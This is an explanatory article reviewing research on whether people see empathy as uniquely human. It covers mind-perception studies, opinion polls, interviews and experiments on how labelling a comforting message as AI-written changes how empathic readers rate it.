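# Whether empathy is seen as uniquely human, and how this belief affects acceptance of AI in caring roles

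## What does it mean to call empathy uniquely human?

Empathy, in the everyday sense, is the ability to understand and share another person's feelings. Many people believe machines cannot have it, and some conclude that machines should not act as therapists, nurses or companions. But chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of writing, now write messages that many readers find warm and understanding. Psychologists and health researchers study how these beliefs affect people's acceptance of AI in caring roles.

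Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI* retells a story from journalist Laurie Clarke's article in MIT Technology Review. Clarke received an email from her therapist that was longer and more polished than usual. She "initially felt heartened" because the message seemed kind and its length suggested to her that the therapist had taken time over each of her points. Then she noticed an odd font and American-style dashes. The therapist explained that she dictates her longer emails to AI.

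The email read the same before and after. Clarke said she was worried about privacy, since the therapist might have pasted her personal message into OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. She may also have doubted how much time the therapist had spent on the email. Finally, she may have lost the sense that someone felt something for her while writing. This last possibility is the one that matters here, but even it needs to be broken down, because "empathy" covers several capacities.

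### What a comforting reply asks of its author

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, divide empathy into three components. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what another person feels. Emotional empathy, which some papers call affective empathy, is sharing the feeling. Motivational empathy is caring about the other person's welfare and wanting to improve it, which is close to what most people mean by compassion.

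Another patient in Al-Sibai's article, a woman named Hope, wrote to her therapist after her dog died. The reply was tender, but the therapist had left her instructions to the AI at the top. Suppose such a reply had read (the wording is invented): "You sound worn out and lonely without him. My heart aches as I read this. I want to be sure you have company tonight."

To write the opening sentence honestly, an author has to work out from Hope's message that she is tired and lonely. Hope can check this, because she knows whether she is. The sentence about the aching heart is true only if the author feels some version of Hope's grief, and she can't tell that from the words. The wish for company is sincere only if the author cares how Hope's evening goes. She could look for evidence of that in what the author does next, such as phoning her, but a system could also make a scheduled call without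 any concern for her. Philosophers dispute whether this kind of caring requires feeling at all.

Hope's therapist said she had turned to AI because she had never had a dog herself. The language model had no such experience either, but it could supply the wording of shared grief, and the therapist apparently thought the wording was what she lacked.

Expressing a component of empathy is therefore different from having it, and researchers do not always say which they mean. The psychologist Anat Perry told Nautilus that chatbots can express cognitive and motivational empathy but cannot offer the affective kind, which comes from real-life experience. This comparison is a little uneven, since a chatbot can also write a sentence expressing shared grief, and it can signal a wish to help without having one. The questionnaires have a similar ambiguity. Festor and colleagues had people rate whether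 a text's author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". Someone convinced that software feels nothing could still agree with this about a chatbot's message, because the item covers only how the author seems. The item also combines sharing a feeling with having been in a similar situation, though a person can do either without the other.

Definitions of empathy also differ between fields. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, trace this split to the 1950s and 1960s. Outside health care, people usually take empathy to involve both understanding and sharing another person's feelings. Within health care, writers typically mean that a practitioner understands the patient's emotional experience and communicates that understanding, without feeling the same thing. A system that recognizes distress accurately and communicates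 this well therefore arguably meets most of the clinical definition, but it lacks the shared feeling that the everyday definition also requires.

### Minds that plan and minds that feel

Researchers who study mind perception examine which mental capacities people attribute to other beings, including chatbots, whether or not those beings have them. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports the field's best-known survey. Visitors to a website compared thirteen characters two at a time, including a baby, a grown man, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, the respondent answered one question about all 78 possible pairs, such as whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. The 2,399 completed surveys covered eighteen mental capacities and six personal judgments, such as which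 character the respondent liked more.

They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies groups of measurements that rise and fall together, and found two groups. They called the first *experience*, the capacity to sense and feel, which included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. They called the second *agency*, the capacity to think, plan and act, which included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Respondents thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death, and they found it more painful to imagine harming characters with more experience.

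Empathy was not one of the eighteen capacities, so its place in this scheme has to be inferred. Emotional empathy fits easily under experience, because a being that cannot feel grief or pain cannot share anyone else's. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) goes further and calls empathy as a whole "a key manifestation of experience", citing the 2007 survey, but the survey's own results are more mixed. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) lists how closely each capacity tracks each dimension, with 1 as a perfect match. "Understanding how others are feeling", which is very nearly a definition of cognitive empathy, scores 0.83 on agency and 0.54 on experience. Motivational empathy has no clear counterpart. The nearest items are probably desire, which tracks experience somewhat more closely than agency (0.76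 against 0.64), and morality, defined as telling right from wrong and trying to do right, which tracks agency much more closely than experience (0.93 against 0.35).

Sharing another person's feelings and feeling concern for them fall mostly under experience, but understanding those feelings does not. A person can therefore believe, without contradiction, that a chatbot understands exactly how she feels but feels nothing itself.

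### Why people can grant warmth to a dog and deny it to a machine

People don't see feeling as unique to humans. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 US adults each rate half of a set of 26 entities on questions such as "To what extent can this entity experience physical or emotional pain?" ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. The AI with the highest score for experience, a robot dog named Jennie, still scored far below an ant, so "uniquely human" seems to be the wrong phrase for what machines are supposed to lack.

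*Dehumanization* (Haslam, 2006) draws a distinction that explains why people still call empathy uniquely human. The paper is about how people deny full humanness to other people, and it uses machines only as a comparison. Haslam argued that "human" has two senses. Uniquely human traits distinguish people from animals. Human nature traits are the ones people regard as typical of humans or essential to them, whether or not other creatures share them. Similarly, he noted, wings are a core feature of birds but don't reliably distinguish birds from other creatures.

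Haslam and his co-workers tested this by having participants rate personality traits on two statements: that the trait is exclusively human and "does not apply to other species", and that it "is an aspect of human nature". In three studies the two sets of ratings were either unrelated or negatively related. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, an account by Haslam's group for general readers, reports that people see politeness as unique to humans but not as part of human nature, curiosity the other way round, imagination as both and timidity as neither. People tend to see refinement, self-control and higher reasoning as uniquely human, and warmth and emotion as part of human nature.

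Each sense contrasts humans with something different. A person without the uniquely human traits resembles an animal, while a person without human nature resembles a machine. *Subhuman, Inhuman, and Superhuman* (Haslam, Suitner and colleagues, 2008) found this pattern in people's beliefs in Australia, China and Italy. Participants saw animals as lacking higher thought and refined emotion, and robots as chiefly lacking emotion and desire. A dog that lies down beside its grieving owner therefore doesn't contradict the belief that warmth is deeply human, because that belief separates humans from machines such as chatbots, not from animals.

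In-Mind matches the two senses to Gray and colleagues' dimensions, with agency separating humans from animals and experience separating humans from robots. The match is good but rough. For example, psychologists treat embarrassment as a uniquely human emotion, but the 2007 survey groups it under experience.

Haslam also reports that people see human nature traits as inborn, biologically based and hard to change, and uniquely human traits as products of upbringing and culture. He did not apply this to AI. If this does carry over, it would help explain why some people who think a chatbot lacks warmth quickly conclude that no machine will ever have it. They would see warmth as inborn rather than as a skill that better engineering could add.

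### Four claims that studies often run together

That last step combines two separate beliefs, and the same phrase can express at least two more. The questions in the table illustrate how a researcher might tell them apart.

| Claim | What would measure it |
|---|---|
| AI now lacks empathy | "Can today's AI systems understand what a person feels? Share it? Care about it?", with a separate answer for each |
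| No machine could have empathy | "Could any machine, however advanced, ever share a person's feelings?" |
| Only humans have empathy | The same questions about dogs, chimpanzees and machines |
| Care ought to come from a being that has empathy | "Suppose an AI that feels nothing gives better care than a person. Should a person still do the job?" |

The top three are descriptive beliefs about what AI and other beings are or can do. The last is a normative belief about what ought to be so. These beliefs imply less about one another than they seem to. Someone who thinks that only humans have empathy must think that AI lacks it today, but can leave open whether future AI could have it. Someone who thinks no machine could ever have empathy can still believe that dogs do. None of the descriptive beliefs determines who should sit with a dying patient. A person can be certain that software feels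 nothing and still welcome it in a hospital because it never gets tired or short-tempered.

Existing questionnaires measure some of these beliefs better than others. Raveendhran and Foulk measured the belief about present AI by asking 199 employed US adults how far they expect AI systems to have the capacity to "be concerned about humans", "feel sorry for humans" and "understand how humans feel", and averaged their answers. Concern is motivational, understanding is cognitive, and feeling sorry is closer to pity. No item covers sharing a feeling. A low average shows that people expect little empathy from AI, but not which part they think is missing. Haslam's "exclusively human" statement mentions other species, and a chatbot is not a species, so agreement with it doesn't clearly show what people believe about machines.

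The normative belief is the hardest to isolate, because a survey respondent who would rather have a human therapist may simply expect a human to do the job better. An experiment can separate the belief from that expectation by telling one group that the AI performs as well as a person and another group that it performs better. Opposition based on results fades as the stated performance rises, so opposition that remains even when people assume the AI is better is based on principle. People's behavior may also differ from their belief, since someone who thinks therapists should be human may still use a chatbot late at night.

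### Reading the experiments

Much of the evidence comes from studies in which people rate comforting texts. Researchers usually report the size of a difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, relationship advice written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, averaged 4.08 out of 5 for cognitive empathy, while advice by people averaged 3.56. The spread was roughly one point, so the gap of 0.52 gives a d of 0.50.

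Raveendhran and Foulk's participants rated humans at 6.41 out of 7 for empathy and AI at 2.69, and the paper reports a d of 1.86. Because the same people gave both ratings, Raveendhran and Foulk divided the average difference between the two ratings by how much that difference varied from person to person, which was about 2 points. Dividing by the spread of the ratings themselves would give a d of about 2.9. The gap is very large either way, but the reported figure is not comparable to a d from a study that compared separate groups.

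The other thing to check is what differed between the texts. When Clarke learned how her therapist's email came about, the wording stayed fixed and her belief about its author changed. A *label effect* is the change in ratings that follows from telling people that AI, and not a person, wrote a text. A *source effect* is the difference between texts that AI wrote and texts that people wrote, whatever the label says. To separate them, a researcher has to put both labels on both kinds of text. Here is a made-up example, with average empathy ratings out of 5 and a spread of one point throughout:

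| | Label says "human" | Label says "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| AI wrote it | 4.1 | 3.8 |

In each column, the AI's texts score 0.5 higher, a source effect of d = 0.5 in the AI's favour. In each row, the "AI" label lowers the score by 0.3, a label effect of d = 0.3 against it. A study that used only truthful labels would compare 3.6 with 3.8 and find a small advantage for AI. It would not show that readers liked the AI's wording considerably more than that but scored it lower when it was labelled as AI.

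## How common is the belief that machines lack empathy?

Most Americans think that AI feels nothing. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,604 US adult citizens that ended on June 1, 2026, 83% agreed that AI "does not feel joy or pain" and has no inner knowledge of love, work, friendship or responsibility. Most of them agreed strongly, while 7% of respondents disagreed and 10% were not sure. The statement came from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, but respect for him probably doesn't explain the result, because YouGov left out his name and people who like him agreed with his ideas about as often as people who don't.

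The question has some weaknesses. It bundles several claims into one sentence, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. It also doesn't mention empathy. People who agree imply that AI lacks emotional empathy, but they may still think a chatbot can recognise when a person is sad.

Respondents were much more divided about AI's ability to think. In the same poll, 43% said AI currently thinks and reasons worse than humans, 21% said about the same and 17% said better. This fits the division of mind perception into agency and experience, since people can rate AI fairly high on agency without granting it any experience.

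Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Of these, 20% agreed that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, can tell right from wrong, and 56% disagreed. Knowing right from wrong is only loosely related to motivational empathy, because a being could have that knowledge without caring about anyone. Eom and colleagues also asked about truthfulness and reliability, but not about feeling or concern.

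In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) asked about sentience, which they defined for respondents as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. According to Ladak and colleagues, 10% of this nationally representative US sample believed that ChatGPT is sentient, and 20% believed that at least some existing AI is.

For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), US adults said which technology first comes to mind when they think about AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, but only 29% gave it, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. When a survey asks about the feelings of "AI" in general, respondents may therefore be judging quite different things.

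### How low people rate AI, and how much systems differ

A poll of this kind counts how many people hold a belief, but doesn't measure how much empathy they think AI has. Raveendhran and Foulk's pilot study, described earlier, gives a better idea of this. They ran it in February 2025 to check an assumption behind their six experiments on AI support. On a 7-point scale, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 4 is the midpoint, AI averaged 2.69 for empathy and humans 6.41. The typical participant therefore disagreed that AI has the capacity for empathy, but not strongly.

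Participants also disagreed much more about AI than about humans (standard deviation 1.59 versus 0.84). With an average of 2.69 for AI, a spread that wide is only possible if some participants rated AI above the midpoint. A minority evidently expected some empathy from AI, though it is unclear from the averaged score whether they had understanding or concern in mind.

The same participants rated how capable they expected humans and AI to be of judging people negatively, for example by disapproving of their behaviour. Humans averaged 6.20 and AI 3.76. Participants therefore seem to expect AI to take less interest in people altogether, whether kind or unkind, so the low empathy score doesn't mean they think of it as callous. Each participant rated both humans and AI, which invites comparison and may have widened the gaps in both the empathy and judgement ratings.

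In a study of 26 entities by Ladak and colleagues, the answer depended on the system. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity and rated it from 0 to 100. The experience score was the average of two ratings, one for pain and one for pleasure. Among the 14 AI systems, it ranged from 4.86 for Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to 16.87 for Jennie, a robot dog. An adult human scored 96.93 and a plate 3.64. The AI systems' agency scores were higher and more varied, from 21.85 for Jennie to 39.42 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Cicero's agency score was not reliably different from a toddler's.

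Two of the chatbots are especially relevant to care. Replika is a companion chatbot whose description mentioned emotional support and "empathic interactions", and Wysa is a mental health chatbot whose description mentioned empathic conversations. Replika scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on experience. Wysa did not differ reliably from ChatGPT, and ChatGPT did not differ reliably from a rock. Participants could therefore read that a chatbot converses empathically and still conclude that it feels almost nothing.

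Jennie, a robot puppy, scored lowest of the 14 systems on agency and highest on experience. Ladak and colleagues suggest that its lifelike appearance and social purpose explain this. If they are right, looking and moving like a puppy makes a machine seem more able to feel than conversing well does. But even Jennie scored 80 points below a human on experience.

Both studies recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative one and found substantial differences in attitudes to AI, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex. The two studies' exact averages may be wrong for the US population, but the overall pattern probably holds, because the gaps are so large and YouGov's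 national poll found a similar pattern.

### Which part of empathy people think is missing

None of these figures separates understanding, sharing and caring. Interviews do this better because people can explain what they mean. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 US chatbot users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, asking first what empathy means in general and then what it means in a chatbot.

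The answers fell into five components. Three are internal: understanding, resonating (having feelings that match the other person's) and caring. They correspond closely to cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy. The other two, expressing and helping, are visible to an observer.

Participants thought that chatbots could understand feelings, express empathy and help. They inferred understanding from what the chatbot did, such as remembering a detail, asking a perceptive follow-up question or naming a feeling they had not mentioned. But most thought that chatbots neither share a person's feelings nor care about the person. One participant said that a chatbot is "just understanding on a theoretical level". Almost all described AI empathy as a programmed imitation.

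Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had perceived empathy from a chatbot at least once, and all 21 had used chatbots for therapy or companionship. These people were probably among the most likely to say that chatbots care, but most of them denied it. This suggests that the belief that machines lack empathy can persist despite many comforting conversations. Participants still reported telling chatbots highly sensitive things because the replies were perceptive and useful.

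The phrase "uniquely human" itself appears in a German study. Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, conducted 36 telephone interviews with kidney transplant patients, 21 of them together with a support person such as a spouse. They report that 26 of the 36 presumed empathy to be uniquely human. This is weaker evidence than it looks:

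- The phrase appears in the paper's discussion and may be the researchers' own summary. In the results, 26 of 36 is the number of patients who were concerned that AI cannot replicate human empathy and individualised care, which is a different belief.
- The paper gives 26 of 36 as 73% in one place and 78% in another. The correct figure is 72%.
- The AI in question was a model that predicts the risk of losing the transplanted kidney within 360 days. Nobody had designed it to comfort patients or even talk to them, and 31 of the 36 felt they knew too little about it.

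These patients mostly feared losing contact with their doctor. In 29 interviews they raised the lack of "human touch", which included personal communication and attention to their circumstances as well as empathy. One man said, "People don't want to only talk to a computer." Thirty trusted their doctor more than the system with final treatment decisions, and none trusted the system more. Some conceded that AI might seem more attentive than a doctor who is short of time.

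*Existing Barriers Faced by and Future Design Recommendations for Direct-to-Consumer Health Care* (He, Zheng and Ding, 2023) reviewed 32 studies of AI health apps for the general public. In eight of them, users felt that AI lacked empathy and was impersonal. Many of the other studies tested things like diagnostic accuracy and may not have covered empathy, so this count doesn't show what share of users felt this way.

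Only two of the eight studies reported that users thought AI couldn't understand emotional problems. Two others were about how an app delivered bad news, such as by presenting complex information about a disease with no person present. A human doctor can deliver bad news badly too, and a better-designed app might avoid the problem without feeling anything. He and colleagues stopped searching in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, so most of the apps were probably much less fluent than current chatbots.

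### Differences by age, use, country and time

In YouGov's poll, 48% of adults under 45 said that AI reasons as well as humans or better, compared with 31% of older adults. Younger adults may well also be less sure that AI feels nothing, but most of them think so. YouGov did not publish an age breakdown for the statement about joy and pain, but the poll's other figures imply that about 44% of respondents were under 45. Even if everyone who did not agree with the statement was under 45, about six in ten of that age group would still have agreed.

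Evidence on whether using AI changes this belief is limited and mixed. Ladak and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts. Raveendhran and Foulk also warn that expectations may shift as people gain experience with AI support. But the regular users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed still denied that chatbots share feelings or care. Perhaps use mainly raises people's opinion of how well AI understands them, but testing this would require following the same people over time and asking about each component of empathy separately.

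People can also become attached to a system without coming to believe that it feels. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research centre at Elon University, reports that 27% of US adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models, and that these users have formed bonds of connection and trust with them. One of Cao and colleagues' participants said that you get to "fake yourself into believing" that the empathy is real, because that is more comforting.

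All the national figures above are American, so they cannot show whether the belief varies between countries. It is clearly not confined to the US. The eight studies in the health app review came from research teams in countries including Saudi Arabia, China, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Australia, and the kidney patients were German. But these studies used different questions with very different groups, so their results cannot be used to rank countries. Surveys show that fear of AI in particular jobs varies between countries, but that is a separate matter.

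It is also hard to tell whether the belief has changed over time. The AIMS survey of US adults, which Anthis and colleagues' paper draws on, has included questions about AI minds since 2021. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that people attributed more mental capacities to AI in 2023 than in 2021. But the share who thought that sentient AI already exists rose only slightly, from 18% to 20%.

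In YouGov's 2026 survey, only 7% rejected the claim that AI feels nothing. This does not show that belief in machine feeling has since fallen sharply, because the questions are too different to compare. A person who suspects that one advanced system is sentient could say yes to "at least some" existing AI and still agree that AI in general does not feel joy or pain.

### Whether any machine could have empathy

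Most of this evidence concerns what AI is like now. The table compares it with the four claims set out earlier.

| Source | What people judged | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Whether AI feels joy or pain | AI now lacks empathy (emotional only) |
| Anthis and colleagues | Whether ChatGPT, or any existing AI, is sentient | AI now lacks empathy (emotional only) |
| Raveendhran and Foulk | Whether AI can understand, feel sorry and be concerned | AI now lacks empathy (components mixed) |
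| Ladak and colleagues | Pain and pleasure in machines, animals, people and objects | AI now lacks empathy; indirectly, only humans have it |
| Cao and colleagues | Which components of empathy chatbots have | AI now lacks empathy (each component separately) |
| Sassi and colleagues | What AI would do to kidney care | AI lacks empathy, only humans have it, and doctors should decide, all mixed together |
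| He and colleagues | Experiences with health apps | AI now lacks empathy (often its manner) |

Of the studies in the table, only Ladak and colleagues' allows a comparison with animals, and as noted earlier, it counts against the claim that only humans can feel. The kidney patients, who insisted that doctors should make the decisions, came closest to saying that care should come from a being with empathy. But they also worried about errors and accountability, so their insistence may have had nothing to do with empathy.

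The table has no figure for the belief that no machine could ever have empathy. The closest figures come from the 2021 round of Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which asked whether it is possible for AI to be sentient. Among US adults, 24% said it is not possible, 35% said it is possible and 42% were not sure. On average, respondents to the same survey gave a 60% chance that robots or AIs will be sentient within the next 100 years.

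These answers are now old, and they concern sentience rather than empathy; a machine might feel pain without caring about anyone else's. Still, about four in five Americans in YouGov's poll say that AI does not feel, while only about one in four of these respondents ruled out sentient AI when asked whether it is possible. The previous section suggested that people who see warmth as inborn might conclude that no machine will ever have it. If people reason about warmth as they do about sentience, only a minority would draw that conclusion, and the largest group would not know.

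Some of Cao and colleagues' participants went further than saying that chatbots lack empathy today. One said, "I just fundamentally don't think AI chatbots could have empathy." But the interviewers had not asked about other kinds of machine.

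## Does a caring message lose value when people think AI wrote it?

Most people believe that AI feels nothing, but many prefer its comforting messages when they don't know who wrote them. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), published in the British Medical Bulletin, reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots' replies to patients with health professionals' replies. In 13 of them, a chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. In the other two, both about dermatology, the doctors did better.

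The reviewers were able to average the results of 13 studies (not quite the same 13, because these include one of the dermatology studies). On average, ChatGPT's replies were rated more empathic by 0.87 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention. With a difference of that size, a reply by ChatGPT would seem more empathic than one by a professional about 73% of the time. But the results ranged from 0.99 standard deviations in favour of the dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of ChatGPT, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting.

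The comparison may also overstate AI's advantage. In all 15 studies, raters judged written text, which leaves out a doctor's voice and body language. The raters were clinicians, students or other patients, not the patients who had asked the questions. Fourteen studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, often a single question. The other, a study of neurologists' replies, used an established ten-item questionnaire and found a difference of only 0.15, the smallest among the pooled studies that favoured ChatGPT.

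The professionals often worked under poor conditions too. Four studies relied on Reddit, where doctors answer strangers for free. In only two of the 15 did professionals reply to their own patients with the records in front of them. The dermatologists won one of these by 0.99, and ChatGPT led in the other by 0.48, so both results were worse for AI than the average. Two studies are too few to be sure, but knowing the patient may well help a doctor write a warmer reply.

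However, the pooled studies all tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old models. A reply can also sound kind and still give bad advice, but none of the studies measured harms, such as a missed warning sign, as Howick, one of the reviewers, notes in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (2025).

### How patients rate the same kind of text

Most studies with patients as raters also find that AI's answers are rated as more empathetic. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes one in which 64 patients, who didn't know who had written each answer, gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians' answers 2.70. But *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* reports a small difference in favor of physicians. A patient panel judged replies to messages from people with cancer,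 and for questions about patient education, the median empathy score was 4 for both the chatbot and the physicians, but more of the physicians' ratings reached 5.

Mayo Clinic researchers enrolled 202 palliative care patients with cancer in a trial, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial records. Each patient read two short empathic statements about serious illness, one by AI and one by a palliative care physician, both written to the same instructions. *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a summary by the Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC), reports that 72.4% preferred the AI's statement, possibly because its language was more positive.

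These patients are much more like the people who would receive such messages than students or online volunteers are. However, half of the trial's surveys named the authors and half did not, and CAPC's summary doesn't say which patients the 72.4% covers. The figure may combine patients who knew who wrote the statements with patients who didn't. Choosing between two brief statements is also very different from having a conversation about dying.

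### Why the wording does well

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) compared one physician's answer with one ChatGPT answer for each of 65 patient questions from Reddit. Eleven research assistants, who didn't know that AI was involved, coded the answers. They found more validation of the patient's feelings, more reassurance and more signs of attentive listening in ChatGPT's answers. The largest difference was that the physicians seemed much more hurried (d = 1.82).

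Length probably contributes to this. In their review, Howcroft and colleagues mention two studies in which shorter AI replies seemed less empathic, and in one of them brief ChatGPT replies did not reliably beat the professionals'.

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* identified ten tactics that writers use to express empathy, such as paraphrasing what the other person said. A single template, or set sequence of these tactics, fitted between 83% and 90% of the AI replies in the paper's main sample. Human replies varied more. Someone who rates only one or two messages can't notice the pattern, but someone who talks to a chatbot every night might, and the AI replies could then lose their advantage over human ones.

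### What changes when the label says AI

Ratings without labels show how good the words are, but in real life people usually have some idea of who is writing to them. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of the words from the effect of who people think wrote them. Participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from either a person or Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat. The researchers also told them who had written it, sometimes falsely (Labroots, 2024). This gives the same four combinations as the made-up table in the first section.

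Participants felt more heard when AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed AI had written it. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, note that when the labels in this experiment were truthful, participants felt equally heard by people and by AI. The negative effect of the AI label was about as large as the positive effect of the AI's wording.

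Rubin, Li and colleagues (a different team from Ruben and colleagues) tested whether people value an empathic reply differently depending on whether they think a human or AI wrote it. Their 2025 paper, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, reports nine studies with 6,282 people in total. In the first, 725 participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. GPT-4 wrote every reply, but some participants believed theirs came from another participant, while others believed it came from AI.

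Participants who believed that a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic (d = 0.34). Across the studies, they also found it more supportive and reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. Because AI wrote all the replies, we can't tell from these comparisons whether a person would have written a better or worse one.

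Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study as a class project at Stanford, with 272 participants and a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. People who thought AI had written the reply rated it lower, and this effect was somewhat larger than in the first study (d = 0.47). But both groups still gave the reply an average of at least 8 out of 10 for empathy.

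### The label mostly affects sharing and caring

Most people in the surveys and interviews described earlier doubted that AI feels anything, but many were willing to believe that it understands. If these beliefs cause the label effect, labeling a message as AI-written should lower its value more when it claims a feeling ("my heart aches as I read this") than when it shows understanding ("you sound worn out and lonely").

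Rubin and colleagues tested this by prompting the model to write replies that emphasised one component of empathy. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that participants rated replies emphasising emotional or motivational empathy higher if they thought a person had written them, but rated those emphasising cognitive empathy almost the same whoever they thought the writer was.

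Zhao instead gave all participants a reply that combined cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy, and asked them to rate each component separately. The AI label clearly lowered ratings of emotional and motivational empathy. It lowered ratings of cognitive empathy less, and this drop was not statistically reliable. Rubin's team found this pattern in their second study but not in their first, so the evidence is good but not completely consistent.

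### Waiting for a person

In another study by Rubin and colleagues, participants could get an immediate reply from AI or wait for one from a person. Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the person's reply. The university's press release, which Neuroscience News published as *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, describes shorter waits of days or weeks.

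Presumably nobody waited two years, so the 40% reflects what people said they would accept. Their answer is still strange if they wanted comfort, because most everyday troubles will have passed by then. They explained that a person would understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, some even chose to wait for a person who would read their story and send no reply, so for them the value can't have been in the wording.

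The other 60% preferred the chatbot's immediate answer. Those who chose AI did so mainly for speed or out of curiosity. These choices are hard to predict from ratings, because people can prefer a human source even when they rate AI empathy higher (*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*).

### Experiments in which AI stayed ahead

Four experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues seem to contradict this. Their 556 participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. For the first two experiments, the researchers had ten people write the human replies and used those from the best five writers. For the last two, they recruited five trained volunteers from a crisis helpline in Toronto.

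In every experiment, participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than the human ones, even when they knew who had written them. In the fourth experiment, where everyone saw the true authors, the AI's replies averaged 3.91 out of 5 and the crisis volunteers' replies averaged 3.41.

But the second and third experiments also show that the labels mattered. Some participants saw the true authors and others did not:

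| | AI's lead, authors hidden | AI's lead, authors shown |
|---|---|---|
| Against selected writers | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Against crisis volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Labeling each reply as written by AI or a person removed more than half of the AI's lead in both cases. It also lowered the share of comparisons in which participants thought the AI's reply was better, from 68% to 57% against the selected writers and from 74% to 62% against the volunteers. Because both labels appeared together, the experiments can't show how much of this came from participants marking AI down and how much from marking people up.

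The human comparison is also weaker than the title's "expert humans" implies. Each set of human replies came from only five writers, and the crisis volunteers had trained to help people over the telephone, where tone and timing matter a lot. Their written replies did no better than those of the selected amateurs.

Festor and colleagues found even less sign of a label effect. In their first experiment, 641 participants each rated five pieces of advice for a friend facing a break-up. People had written half of the 100 texts and GPT-4 the other half, and the labels had no connection with the true author. A third group saw no label. These were the average ratings for the two labelled groups:

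| | Label says "human" | Label says "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, a person wrote it | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Overall quality, AI wrote it | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Emotional empathy, a person wrote it | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| Emotional empathy, AI wrote it | 3.34 | 3.23 |

Participants rated the overall quality of the AI's advice 4.13 when they thought a person had written it and 3.91 when they thought AI had, a drop of 0.22. When AI and human advice were both labeled as human, the AI's advice scored 0.49 higher, so it still scored higher when both were labeled correctly (3.91 versus 3.64). Ratings of cognitive and motivational empathy followed the same pattern.

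Emotional empathy did not follow this pattern, because the AI's wording had no advantage there. AI texts were rated slightly lower than human texts, though the difference was too small to be reliable. With honest labels, human texts scored 3.46 and AI texts 3.23. This gap is also small, but it is in the opposite direction from the other results.

Festor and colleagues concluded that the first experiment provided no evidence of a label effect, partly because they used a strict standard. They counted a result only if it would turn up by chance less than one time in a hundred, whereas most psychologists accept one in twenty. The label's effect on quality would have met the looser standard. In both experiments, all four ratings were lower under the AI label for both kinds of text, which makes 16 comparisons out of 16. Because the same people gave all four ratings, this isn't as strong as 16 separate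 results, but it looks much more like a small effect than none.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

One possible explanation is that Festor and colleagues' participants didn't take in the label. The researchers recruited 931 people for the first experiment and excluded 288 who could not correctly recall their instructions. If so many forgot the label, others may have barely thought about it while rating.

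The number is a little misleading, however. Only 155 people remained in the group without a label, compared with 218 in the "human" group and 268 in the "AI" group. If the groups started out about equal, roughly half of those who failed had no label to remember. Among people who had one, the failure rate would have been about a fifth.

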